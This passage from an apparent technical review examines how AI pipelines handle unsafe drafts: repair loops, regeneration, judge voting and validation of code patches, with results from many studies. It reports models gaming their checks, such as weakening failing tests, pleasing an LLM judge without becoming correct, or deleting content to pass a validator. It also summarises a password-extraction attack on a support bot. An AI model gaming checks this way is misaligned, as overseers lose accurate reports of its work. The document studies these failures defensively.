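Agyekum and Santos compared the results before and after 4,440 repairs. They found that 24.8% of repairs made at least one passing check fail by a broad count, and 5.2% did by a strict count. The broad count is too high because one check can apply to several items. If one storage bucket passes and another fails both before and after the repair, the broad count includes a new failure even though neither result changed. The strict count requires the check to pass for every item before the repair and fail for every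 item afterwards, so it misses a repair that breaks only one of two buckets. The true rate presumably lies between the two.

By the broad count, repairs that broke a check changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for the others. Usually the model had added, removed or renamed whole components while fixing something else, and the new version had lost a security setting. Vague feedback makes this more likely. *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026) found that repairs tended to stay local when a report gave a specific location, while vague reports led to edits across many files, and later rounds had to undo the damage.

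Conductor's repair prompt tells the model to change nothing else, but the model may not comply. *Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints* (2025) enforces the restriction in software. The model proposes edits from a permitted list, such as replacing a value or adding a required object, and a program verifies each edit before applying it.

Narrow edits make damage less likely, but the pipeline still has to rerun every check, including those the draft passed earlier. If the model shortens a reply to fix its tone, it may delete the sentence about the five working days. Facts outside the draft can change too. A staff member may have refunded the kettle while the model was rewriting the message, so the check for an earlier refund must run again just before payment. Wahi limits the extra work by sending each revised change back through the quick mechanical checks first, so the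 judge reviews only changes that pass them.

Some loops also build only on repairs that make progress. *Post-SQLFix* (2026), which corrects database queries, requires each repair to reduce the number of violations. This prevents the loop from endlessly swapping one fault for another, but it gives every fault equal weight. A repair that fixed two misspelt column names but exposed one customer's address would still count as progress.

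### Where to set the limit

*Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest comparison of repair limits. It compares four existing programming tools that have repair loops with a plain loop that returns errors to a model as a human user might. The tasks were writing code, writing tests and translating code between languages. Each tool ran with Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and GPT-4o mini, and could make up to ten repairs. The figures below are the average percentage increase in completed tasks over the previous step, so 100% means the number doubled.

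| Tool | Task | Repair 1 | Repair 2 | Repair 3 | Repair 4 | Repair 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | Writing tests | 266.7% | 92.2% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 5.9% |
| CASCADE | Writing tests | 14.3% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| INTERVENOR | Writing code | 6.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter | Writing code | 4.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests left out of the first prompt | Writing code | 871.4% | 11.0% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
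| LDB | Translating code | 31.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Most of the gain came in the first three or four repairs, and no step after the fifth added more than 2%. The two versions of OpenCodeInterpreter show why a large gain from repair can be misleading. In one, the model had the tests before writing its first draft, while in the other it got information about them only after failing, so the first "repair" mostly supplied information that the developer could have put in the original prompt.

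Kiecker and colleagues did not repeat every configuration, so some of the small differences may be due to chance. They chose low-cost models and note that stronger ones may need fewer repairs. They counted a task as complete when the code passed automated checks, but code that passes may still be incorrect.

Other studies point to similar limits. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models up to four repairs on short programming problems, and the first two repairs produced 76% to 95% of the gain. Models repaired about 77% of references to undefined names but only about 45% of logical mistakes. Agyekum and Santos recommend stopping after the third repair. But in tests by Jiang and colleagues, several models were still getting better at meeting exact word counts near the eighth revision, so a limit of three is only a sensible starting point for a developer's own tests.

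A loop can also check for signs that it is stuck. *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a loop that calls in a person when the number of violations has not fallen for three rounds. The system in *Selective Retrieval Routing for Multi-Violation Knowledge Graph Repair* (2026), which corrects databases of linked facts, stops after five rounds without progress. Jiang and colleagues found that failing models often returned an earlier draft word for word, and that models that did this were much less likely to recover. Software can detect such a repeat with very little computation and end the loop early.

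The repair limit has to apply across messages as well as within each one. If the shop allows three repairs per message, a customer whose request fails can send it again, and the count restarts at zero. Someone probing the checks can make unlimited attempts unless the shop also counts failures by customer and by order.

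## Choosing between refusing, repairing and regenerating

When a validator catches an unsafe draft, refusing is the only option that cannot release unsafe output. Repairing or regenerating the draft may still give the customer an answer, but the new draft can also be unsafe, and the validator can miss it.

Suppose the shop's model writes 1,000 drafts, 100 of them unsafe, and the checker catches 90 of the 100. If the shop refuses all 90, 10 unsafe drafts reach customers. If it repairs them instead and the repair fixes 60, the other 30 are still unsafe and the checker has to examine them again. If it misses 10% of those, 3 more reach customers, for a total of 13, but 60 customers get a usable answer. The table adds some variations. The figures are invented and hold only if the checker never rejects a safe draft.

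| Response to the 90 caught drafts | Unsafe drafts released in total | Usable answers recovered | Requests still refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Repair once, recheck misses 10% | 13 | 60 | 27 |
| Repair once, recheck misses 30% | 19 | 60 | 21 |
| Regenerate once, 10% of new drafts unsafe | 11 | 81 | 8 |
| Regenerate once, 50% of new drafts unsafe | 14 or 15 | 45 | 40 or 41 |

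The recheck could plausibly miss 30% of harmful drafts even if the first check misses only 10%. The 30 drafts that the repair failed to fix are probably harder cases than average. The model was also given the checker's objection, so it may delete the phrase that led the checker to flag the draft and leave the harm in place.

More repair attempts make this worse. Suppose those 30 drafts can never be fixed and the shop allows three repairs for each. If the recheck misses 10% of them each time, it will eventually release about 8, bringing the total to 18. If it misses 30%, it will release about 20, bringing the total to 30, three times the 10 released under refusal.

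Whether regeneration produces a safe draft depends on why the first one failed. If the first failed by chance, a new draft is as likely to be safe as any other, but if something in the request provokes unsafe drafts, the next one will probably be unsafe too.

### Why a late pass deserves less trust

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a limit on what regeneration can achieve. For a given request, let *a* be the chance that a draft is good and passes the check, and *s* the chance that a draft passes at all, good or bad. If the drafts are independent and the pipeline may draw up to *N* of them, then:

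*chance of releasing a good draft = (a ÷ s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)*

The second factor approaches 1 as *N* grows, so the chance of success can never exceed *a ÷ s*, the share of passing drafts that are good. For example, if the model answers a difficult request safely only 20% of the time, and the checker passes 95% of safe drafts and 10% of unsafe ones, then *a* is 0.19 and *s* is 0.19 + 0.08 = 0.27. The chance of releasing something unsafe is 8% with one draft, 21% with up to four, and 30% with no limit. The risk rises because the pipeline keeps generating drafts until one passes, even though the checker's error rates stay the same.

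Easy requests usually pass at once, so those that remain after several attempts are mostly difficult. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured how this affects the quality of passing solutions to mathematics problems. A small model wrote up to eight solutions to each problem, and software passed any solution whose final answer matched the reference. Three mathematicians with PhDs then graded 300 of the passing solutions without knowing how many attempts each problem had needed. They judged 28% to be wrong when the first pass came on the first or second attempt, 35% when it came on the third or fourth, and 49% when it came on the fifth to eighth. These solutions had typically reached the right answer through unsound reasoning. The stricter of two LLM judges found only 12%, 18% and 24% to be wrong, so a team relying on it would have underestimated the error rates by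 about half.

How many attempts are worthwhile depends on how much harm releasing a bad answer would do. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) gave a model one point for each correct program and deducted up to eight for each faulty program that passed the tests. Even with no deduction for computation, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer. For weak models, it could be zero if the deduction for a faulty program was more than one point. In the example above, unlimited regeneration produces about 2.4 safe answers for each unsafe one. That ratio might be acceptable if an unsafe answer gives a wrong delivery date, but not if it reveals another customer's address.

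A developer who changes the model has to redo this calculation, because stronger models make fewer mistakes but the ones they make are harder to catch. On one set of programming tasks, Iyengar found that the standard tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an old and weak model, and 31% of those written by the much stronger GPT-4o.

### Voting on each draft

A pipeline that regenerates can use a stricter check than one that refuses, because wrongly rejecting a safe draft leads to another draft instead of a lost request. In Iyengar's analysis of AI agents fixing software faults, an LLM check lowered the share of faults resolved from 32.5% to 25.1% when the agent had only one attempt, because the check rejected correct fixes and the agent could not replace them. With four or more attempts, a strict check was worth using.

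Watts and Sokol (2026) base their method on this advantage in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*. *N* copies of an LLM judge assess each draft separately. If at least *k* approve, the pipeline releases the draft. Otherwise, the model writes a new one without feedback, and the judges vote again.

Let *a_g* be the chance that a checker approves a good draft and *a_b* the chance that it approves a bad one. If the votes are independent, the chance that a good draft gets at least *k* approvals is:

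*p_g = sum, from i = k to n, of C(n, i) × a_gⁱ × (1 − a_g)ⁿ⁻ⁱ*

Here *C(n, i)* is the number of ways to choose *i* checkers out of *n*. The same formula with *a_b* gives *p_b*, the chance that a bad draft passes. If a share *b* of all drafts are bad, then:

*failure rate = b·p_b ÷ (b·p_b + (1 − b)·p_g)*

This is the share of released outputs that are bad. The denominator is the share of drafts that pass, so dividing 1 by it gives the average number of drafts per release. If one check costs *c_r* times as much as one draft, the average cost of a release, measured in unchecked drafts, is:

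*cost = (1 + n·c_r) ÷ (b·p_b + (1 − b)·p_g)*

Watts and Sokol tried the method on two tasks. In one, GPT-4o-mini solved an algebra problem, and a scripted user then insisted on a wrong answer. The model gave a wrong final answer in 62 of 100 trials, so *b* is 0.62. The checkers, also GPT-4o-mini, approved correct answers 72.9% of the time and wrong ones 20.6% of the time, and each check cost 0.293 as much as a draft. With six checkers, the formulas give:

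| Approvals required | Good drafts that pass | Bad drafts that pass | Failure rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 95.0% | 10.6% | 15.4% | 6.5 |
| 4 of 6 | 79.6% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 8.8 |
| 5 of 6 | 48.5% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 14.9 |

Watts and Sokol state that they required four approvals, but their figures fit a threshold of three. These include the predicted failure rate of 15.5%, the observed rate of 15.6%, the observed cost of 6.61 and the share of drafts that passed (1,000 out of 2,405). The discrepancy probably arose because *k* counted disapprovals in the 2024 version of the paper. In that version, a draft failed if four of the six checkers objected, so three approvals were enough to pass. The test supports the formula when it is applied with *k* = 3.

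In the other task, a customer-service bot running on GPT-3.5 had to keep a password secret from a user whose prompt was designed to extract it. The bot revealed some or all of the password in 11 of 50 trials (22%). With six checkers voting, 32 of 1,000 released replies (3.2%) did so, compared with the 2.2% the formula had predicted.

That agreement is partly luck. In the run with voting, only 168 of the 1,137 drafts (14.8%) were unsafe, a lower rate than the first 50 trials had suggested. But 32 of those 168 (19%) passed, while the formula with three approvals predicts 8%. Some unsafe replies are much more convincing than others, and an average approval rate doesn't show this. Watts and Sokol anticipated the problem with a second estimator, which uses a separate approval rate for each sampled draft, and it predicted 4.2%. Each check also cost more than a draft, so a reply released after voting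 cost nearly eleven times as much as an unchecked one. Running the checkers in sequence, and stopping once the outcome is certain, would save some of that.

### How far voting can lower the failure rate

Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate can fall exponentially as spending rises, if the developer increases *n* and *k* in a suitable proportion. The proof assumes that the output the checkers approve most often is safe. If they approve some unsafe output more often than every safe one, stricter voting selects for the unsafe output.

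Suppose 1% of the shop's drafts contain a plausible lie and the rest are safe. Each checker approves 95% of the drafts with the lie and 90% of the safe ones. If the shop releases only drafts that all 6 checkers approve, 1.4% of released answers contain the lie. The share rises to 2.9% with 20 checkers and 13% with 50.

Watts and Sokol report that their condition held in both tests, but they could check it only on 100 drafts for one task and 50 for the other. A sample of 50 has a 95% chance of missing a fault that occurs once in a thousand drafts. They acknowledge that nobody can guarantee the condition with so many possible replies.

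The most striking figures are extrapolations to a failure rate of one in a trillion. The lowest measured rate was 3.2%, about 30 billion times higher. According to the second estimator, reaching one in a trillion would cost about 109 times as much as an unchecked answer on the algebra task and 160 times as much on the password task. The simpler formula gives 50 and 41.

The models were also old, which matters because the method needs checkers whose verdicts vary. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged each of 774 agent runs eight times and gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them. If a judge this consistent approves a bad draft once, it will probably approve it again, so more votes from it add little.

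Using different judges has limited benefit because, as Yang found, they tend to miss the same cases. When all nine judges in Kohli's panel agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent votes would have given 99.99%. Iyengar compared a single verdict with a majority of nine, drawing each vote at random from a pool of eight LLM judges. On mathematics problems, the majority accepted slightly more correct answers (95.5% instead of 93.1%) but also more wrong ones (53.4% instead of 50.7%), so overall accuracy hardly changed. On graduate-level science questions, voting cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and was clearly worthwhile. Extra votes make regeneration less reliable in the long run if they raise the acceptance rate of bad drafts by a larger factor than that of good ones. Developers can check for this by having the judges vote on a few hundred labelled drafts.

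A pipeline can also use several models to decide when not to answer. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) combines the output probabilities of several models and abstains when they don't agree enough. Some requests go unanswered, but the pipeline doesn't give an unsafe draft repeated chances to pass.

### Feedback or a fresh start

Many tests of repair compare it with not trying again, so the gains they find may come from the extra attempt rather than the feedback. Yuvraj Verma's *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) made a fairer comparison, between repair and retrying without feedback, and gave small models up to eight retries on 378 short programming tasks. Arimbur ran a similar comparison with larger models, allowing five attempts on 164 tasks.

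| Model | Test | Solved with repair | Solved with regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | Verma | 68.8% | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | Verma | 73.5% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Verma | 81.0% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arimbur | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | Arimbur | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Arimbur | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Arimbur | 93.3% | 90.9% |

Regeneration worked better than repair with the small models, but repair matched or beat it with the larger ones. Verma attributes the small models' trouble to *anchoring*. When the prompt contained the failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% when the model started afresh. Giving the model test results had no measurable benefit over telling it only that the program was wrong. Across six model configurations, anchoring did the most harm where first attempts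 were worst.

With the larger models, repair also used about half as many tokens as regeneration. Arimbur's comparison is less controlled than Verma's because the model sampled regenerated answers with more randomness than repairs. The task also matters. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), verifier feedback beat independent restarts by about 14 percentage points on one set of planning problems.

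A repaired answer to a customer can pass its checks and still be worse than the original, whereas a program either passes its tests or doesn't. *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) compared methods on 426 answers that had scored below 7 out of 10 from an automated evaluator of qualities such as privacy, reliability and transparency. Each method had up to three rounds, and an LLM judge rated how useful the results were.

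| Method | Reached the pass mark | Usefulness out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Regeneration | 49.1% | 4.74 |
| Repair by the original model | 60.3% | 4.78 |
| Rewriting by a safety-tuned model | 96.9% | 3.65 |

Nearly all of the safety-tuned model's answers passed, but they were much less helpful than the originals, which had averaged 4.70 for usefulness. Repair by the original model did not lower average usefulness, but it left 21 answers worse than before. The same evaluator set the pass mark and supplied the feedback, so some of the advantage of both repair methods may come from tailoring answers to that evaluator. The test also provides little evidence about dangerous content, since fewer than 1% of the answers in the wider study had failed on safety.

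### When to use each response

Refusal is the right default when one bad release would do more harm than many lost answers, or when the request itself looks like an attack. With the prompt that extracted the password, for example, every new draft gave the attacker another chance, and six checkers still let through 3.2%. Like the repair limit, a refusal has to hold when the customer resends the message. Refusal also suits drafts that have already failed several repairs. Jiang and colleagues followed 144 outputs that still broke a rule after eight revisions, and only 12 met the rule by the thirty-second revision. If the customer has a legitimate need, the shop can pass such a case to its staff instead.

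Repair works best when the validator can identify the fault exactly and most of the draft is worth keeping. A reply that promises a refund within an hour meets both conditions, since the model need only change one phrase and a rule can confirm the new wording. The model making the repair should be capable. Repair is riskier when the only validator is an LLM judge whose objections the model can satisfy by rephrasing. In that case, the shop should run a different check on the final version.

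Regeneration suits short outputs, small models and faults that seem accidental, especially when the validator can't give a reason for rejecting a draft. To test whether a fault is accidental, the shop can take a hundred requests whose first drafts failed, generate a new draft for each and have a person grade the new drafts. If most are good, regeneration needs few attempts and is fairly safe. If most have the same fault, further drafts mainly give the checker more chances to miss it.

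## What repair loops have achieved in tests

Most tests of repair loops count how many failed outputs pass the validator after repair. A developer also needs to know whether the repaired outputs are safer by a measure the loop didn't use, and whether they are still useful, since passing the validator guarantees neither. For example, if the shop's validator rejects replies that give the wrong refund date, the model can pass by deleting all mention of the refund, which leaves the customer without an answer.

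### Answers to users

The RAIL Guard comparison described earlier used failed answers from a larger test, in which Verma and colleagues gave four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 1,200 prompts about healthcare, finance, law, education, customer support and programming. The evaluator scored the 4,276 usable answers on eight qualities, and 426 (10.0%) fell below the pass mark. When a safety-tuned model rewrote these answers, 96.9% reached the pass mark, compared with 49.1% for regeneration, which Verma and colleagues call block-and-retry.

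Three of the eight qualities account for much of that gap. The evaluator failed 93.0% of all answers on transparency, 92.8% on accountability and 82.5% on inclusivity. Verma and colleagues attribute these failures to the way language models work, but the tests for these qualities may be too strict. When they recalculated the results using only the other five qualities, which they call fixable, block-and-retry succeeded with 79.8% of the answers and repair by the original model with 86.6%, a difference of about 29 answers in 426.

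Usefulness, as rated by GPT-5.2, fell by 22.3% when the safety-tuned model rewrote the answers. When the original model rewrote them, usefulness was not significantly lower than with block-and-retry (*p* = 0.177), but this test did not compare the repaired answers with the answers before repair.

The same evaluator supplied the feedback and scored the results, so the 96.9% measures only how often rewriting satisfied that evaluator. No human graded the repaired answers. The evaluator's quick and detailed modes agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.46), so a different version of the same tool would have scored many answers differently. Answers repaired by the original model averaged 6.71, about the same as the 6.72 for block-and-retry, and both averages were below the pass mark. RAIL Guard therefore shows that repair can help more text pass a validator, but not that the text becomes safer.

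### Tool calls

The other half of RAIL Guard was tested more independently, because three people agreed beforehand which actions would be unsafe. Verma and colleagues wrote 400 scenarios involving payments, patient records, email, files and system administration, and ran each one with four models and four arrangements, for a total of 6,400 runs.

| Arrangement | Runs with an unsafe tool call |
|---|---|
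| No guardrail | 10.6% |
| Check on the agent's text only | 8.1% |
| Check on each tool call before it runs | 7.7% |
| Check on each tool call, and a blocked agent may revise its plan | 7.1% |

The unsafe rate fell from 10.6% to 7.1%, a statistically significant relative reduction of 33%, but most of this came from blocking. Letting the agent revise its plan lowered the rate by a further 0.6 percentage points, or about 10 runs in 1,600, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.614). For GPT-5.3, the unsafe rate was slightly higher with revision (14.0%) than with blocking alone (13.2%).

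Agents revised only 31 plans, too few to show much, though none of the revisions led to a different unsafe call. The paper's text puts the share of tasks completed at 70% to 71% in all four arrangements, but one of its charts shows 34% to 38%. Neither set of figures suggests that the guardrails hindered legitimate work or that repair noticeably helped agents complete more of it.

A guardrail can also replace a risky action directly, without asking the agent for another one. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, trained guardrails to do this in simulated driving and e-commerce. They report that the agents avoided collisions and bankruptcy and still performed their tasks. Such outcomes are better evidence than the guardrail's own score, because a simulator records a collision whether or not the guardrail predicted it.

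### Code that has to survive a crash

Suppose the shop's refund program credits the customer and then marks the order as refunded. If the server stops between the two steps and an operator runs the job again, the customer gets the money twice. *Safe by Accident* (Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar, 2026) tested for this kind of fault. Its software stopped each program just before it wrote to a database, changed a file or sent an email, then ran the program again and inspected what was left.

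Ten models each tried to repair the same 265 unsafe programs, which had been written by six small, locally run models. Each repair request stated the requirement and said that testing had found a fault. *Generic* feedback added nothing else. *Static* feedback added a diagnosis from a simple code check, for example that the program saved changes inside a loop, and *runtime* feedback described the crash that had caused the failure. Programs that still failed got a second attempt. A repair counted as a success only if the program still worked and no simulated crash left work half done or done twice.

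| Repairing model | Generic | Static | Runtime | First repairs that no longer worked | Success after a second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 96% | 97% | 98% | 1% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95% | 94% | 98% | 0% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 86% | 86% | 88% | 6% | 97% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85% | 88% | 89% | 3% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 48% | 52% | 51% | 10% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32% | 43% | 38% | 12% | 47% |
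| Seed-Coder-8B | 32% | 39% | 40% | 23% | 47% |
| Devstral Small 2 | 35% | 38% | 35% | 31% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 38% | 27% | 11% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 3% | 8% | 1% | 24% | 8% |

The choice of model mattered far more than the type of feedback. The four models that Mahmud and colleagues accessed over the internet each repaired at least 85% of the programs on the first attempt, while the best of the six local models repaired about half. Averaged over all ten models, the repair rate was 4.9 percentage points higher with static feedback than with generic feedback, and 3.2 points higher with runtime feedback. Generic feedback didn't describe a particular crash, so the strong models' success with it can't have come from patching the one case they had seen.

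Repair also worked better than starting again. When the four stronger models were explicitly asked to write new, crash-safe programs for the same tasks, 59% to 81% of the programs were safe, compared with 87% to 97% after repair. Repair did less well against regeneration in most of the programming comparisons described earlier. It perhaps did better here because a crash-safe program needs a particular structure that a new draft may again lack.

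Between 13% and 34% of the weaker models' repairs introduced a kind of failure that the original program did not have, compared with 0% to 7% for the stronger models. Mahmud and colleagues did not measure how repair affects programs that are already safe, so the harm from a false alarm is unknown.

The software used the same crash tests to find the faults and to judge the repairs, but its verdicts have some independent support. Two people judged 48 of the cases without seeing its verdicts, and both agreed with it on 43. The tests cover only accidents, so a program that passes them all may still be open to attack.

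The experiment also exposed a weakness in validators that run code. By default, Python's database library groups a program's changes so that a crash undoes all of them. Many applications switch this off. In the default mode, 1,092 working database programs left no half-finished changes, but 54% of them left some when grouping was off. A repair loop that tested only in the default mode would have released all of these programs without repairing any.

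### Security flaws in new code

Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2026), in *Helping LLMs improve code generation using feedback from testing and static analysis*, had four older open models write C programs for 100 simple tasks. The models did very poorly at finding faults in their own and each other's programs, but were much better at repair when given outside feedback. They fixed 59% of incorrect programs using the results of failed tests, and 89% of unsafe ones using warnings from Infer, a static analyser developed by Meta. Infer also determined which programs counted as unsafe, so the 89% is the share of flagged programs that passed Infer's checks after repair. Infer can miss real faults and report false ones.

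Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, measured how far an analyser's approval can differ from the verdict of a separate LLM judge. The judge assessed whether each finished program worked and whether it was secure. The methods tested included the existing repair loop FDSP, in which a model proposes fixes until the analyser Bandit gives no more warnings, and Self-Refine, which uses the model's own criticism and no analyser. The results below are for 73 Python tasks, chosen because analysers tend to flag the solutions.

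| Model and method | Works, with no analyser warnings | Secure, according to the judge | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, no repair | 10.0% | 54.3% | 96.3% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, FDSP | 53.9% | 86.8% | 77.6% | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Self-Refine | 26.5% | 72.6% | 89.5% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, no repair | 19.2% | 42.0% | 82.6% | 34.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, FDSP | 47.0% | 69.9% | 52.1% | 30.6% |
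| Qwen2.5-72B, Self-Refine | 18.7% | 55.3% | 58.0% | 25.6% |

FDSP greatly improved both models' programs as measured by the analysers, and the judge also rated more of each model's programs as secure. But with Qwen2.5-72B, FDSP broke so many programs that the share that were both working and secure did not improve. With DeepSeek, that share rose by 13.7 points, even though nearly a fifth of the programs stopped working. Self-Refine did almost as well with DeepSeek, which means that much of the benefit came from revising the code and not from the analyser. FDSP used 9.8 times as many output tokens as writing the program once, and Self-Refine used 18.3 times as many.

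Lunghi and colleagues made 12 such comparisons for methods that used an analyser's warnings, including two in which the model got the warning while it was still writing. The analysers showed a significant improvement in all 12, but the judge confirmed only 2 of these improvements. The judge can also be wrong, since it agreed with each of two human experts on just under three quarters of 50 programs, though the experts agreed with each other on only two thirds.

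A false alarm can do even more damage. In another of their tests, the models wrote web applications that had to accept connections from outside their own container, which required a setting that one analyser flags as a risk. FDSP changed the setting, and the share of DeepSeek's applications that worked fell from 65.9% to 2.4%. No attack succeeded, because none could reach the applications any more. With another method, the models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, even though the prompt told them to put the task before the analyser's advice.

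Analysers also miss most flaws of some kinds. On a third set of tasks, they flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure, so a loop that relied on them would not have repaired the rest. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) gives an extreme example of how missed flaws can make code look safer than it is. One analyser rated 98.5% of the code from a repair method called PromSec as secure, but only 15.5% was both secure and working when the evaluation combined several analysers with functional tests.

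A loop can avoid some of this by testing function and security together. SecGent, the system described in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026), writes both kinds of test before it writes the program. It keeps a revision only if the revision passes a kind of test that the program had failed and still passes whatever the program passed before. On separate tests that the loop had no access to, repair increased the share of programs that were both working and secure by up to 6.7% in relative terms, mainly by getting broken programs to work. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the whole system raised the share from 81.2% to 92.1%. Repair can explain only about half of that rise. SecGent also gives the model descriptions of likely weaknesses before the model starts writing.

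*SecReason* (2026) reports much larger gains from catching vulnerable drafts in a model's reasoning, before it delivers any code. The share of programs that were both secure and working rose from below 15% to between 72.8% and 98.1%. The starting figure is low partly because the comparison includes only tasks where the unassisted model had produced vulnerabilities. Repair at this stage also broke fewer programs in response to false alarms than repair after delivery did.

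### Patches that do half the job

Fixing a flaw in existing software is harder, because the patch has to stop the attack and keep the software working as before. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 41 real flaws to repair. An attacker can exploit these flaws only through a language model, for example by getting it to write a harmful database query. The researchers paired five agents with four models and tested each patch against several variants of the attack as well as normal use. On average, the agents repaired about a quarter of the flaws.

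Of the failed attempts, 469 produced a patch. In 219 of these (47%), the software still worked but the flaw remained. In another 120 (26%), the patch stopped the attack but broke a legitimate function. One patch blocked database queries containing dangerous words such as "attach", so it also rejected harmless queries that used the word as a name. The developers' own patch made the database refuse the dangerous operation itself. In another case, an agent neutralised harmful web code on one route to the screen but left a second route open. Many of these patches would have passed if the tests had checked only that the attack was stopped, or only that the software still worked.

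Testing a patch against a single known attack is a particularly weak check. For *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) collected 112 past security bugs from 84 open-source projects. Of the patches generated with Claude Opus 4.7, 90.2% stopped the known attack, but only 60.7% passed the tests that the projects' developers wrote for their own fixes. Tests that predated the developers' fixes hardly helped to tell good patches from bad, since 94.6% of the patches passed them.

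A patch can be safe and still fail the developers' tests. One bug crashed the programming language PHP when a program asked for a range between a number and an empty list. A patch that refused all mixed inputs would prevent the crash, but it would also reject some that PHP is supposed to accept, such as a number and a digit in quotation marks. *PATCHEVAL* (2025) describes a patch with a worse side effect. It stopped an attack on a login system by leaving the password out of the stored login record, which disrupted normal logins.

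Le and colleagues also measured the effect of showing the agent the attack that would test its patch. They used 62 bugs in the programming language Go and an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.0. When the agent could see the attack, it stopped it in 59 cases instead of 43. The number of patches that passed the developers' tests, which the agent could not see, rose only from 26 to 30.

### Harm from repeated revision

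Each extra round gives a model another chance to break something, as happened in the repairs to cloud configuration files described earlier. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o revised 24 short programs over ten rounds, in response to requests for new features, more speed, better security or vaguer improvements. A static analyser found more vulnerabilities at the end than at the start in 43.7% of the 96 sequences, and in 28.6% of those where every request was for better security. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) likewise found that models asked to improve security often fixed obvious flaws but added new ones.

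These programs began with their defences in place, and revision continued whether or not anything was wrong. A repair loop that stops once the code passes its checks faces less of this risk. The results are more relevant to a loop that keeps revising code that already passes, or to an agent that repeatedly changes the same code.

When Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 Nano revise code and rejected every revision that added a warning, the share of sequences that ended with more serious warnings fell from 11.5% to zero. But Claude Opus 4.5, which reviewed the programs separately, found that hidden security problems had increased in 20.8% of the sequences, compared with 12.5% when nothing was rejected. In one program, the model responded to a request for simpler code by deleting the function that validated users' input, and the remaining code broke none of the analyser's rules.

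Chen and colleagues suggest that the model treats a clean scan as proof of safety and attempts bolder changes. This is hard to establish from these figures because the difference between them, about 20 sequences and 12 out of 96, could be due to chance. The figures do show that the reviewer found problems when the analyser reported zero.

The paper's own system did better, with hidden problems increasing in only 2.1% of sequences. It lists the parts of a program that protect it, such as input validation and permission checks, then rejects any revision that removes one. The system completed 77% of the requested changes, whereas the unprotected model completed all of them.

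### Revisions that only satisfy the check

A repair loop tends to degrade whatever its validator doesn't measure. *Escaping the Self-Repair Trap* (2026) found this in a loop that wrote software tests, ran them and revised the ones that failed. The models often made a failing test pass by weakening it, for example by checking only that there was a result instead of checking that it had the right value.

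LLM judges are open to the same problem. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with a judge's approval as the reward and no reference answers. The share of answers the judge approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Even when judges from three model families all had to approve an answer, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers this training produced. A repair loop doesn't train its model, but Zhou found the same pattern without training when a judge selected the best of several answers. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a 2025 survey, also describes it in repeated revision, where an evaluator's score can keep rising while the output gets worse.

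A team can also overestimate its judge before the loop starts. Wahi adjusted a judge's instructions until it agreed with human reviewers on 80% of a small set of examples, but agreement on the full set was 51.9%. In some early runs, the agents under test could also read the saved results of previous evaluations. Le and colleagues saw agents look up the developers' fix on the web or in the project's history. A patch found this way may be good, but it is poor evidence of how well the loop would handle a new bug.

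### The three measures side by side

The table gives results before and after repair where the studies allow it. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Study and task | Passing the validator | Safer by an independent measure | Still useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma and colleagues, text rewritten by a safety-tuned model | 96.9% passed (block-and-retry: 49.1%) | – | Usefulness fell by 22.3% |
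| Verma and colleagues, text repaired by the original model | 86.6% passed on fixable qualities (block-and-retry: 79.8%) | – | No significant loss |
| Verma and colleagues, tool calls | – | Unsafe runs: 7.7% with blocking, 7.1% with repair added (not significant) | Task completion almost unchanged |
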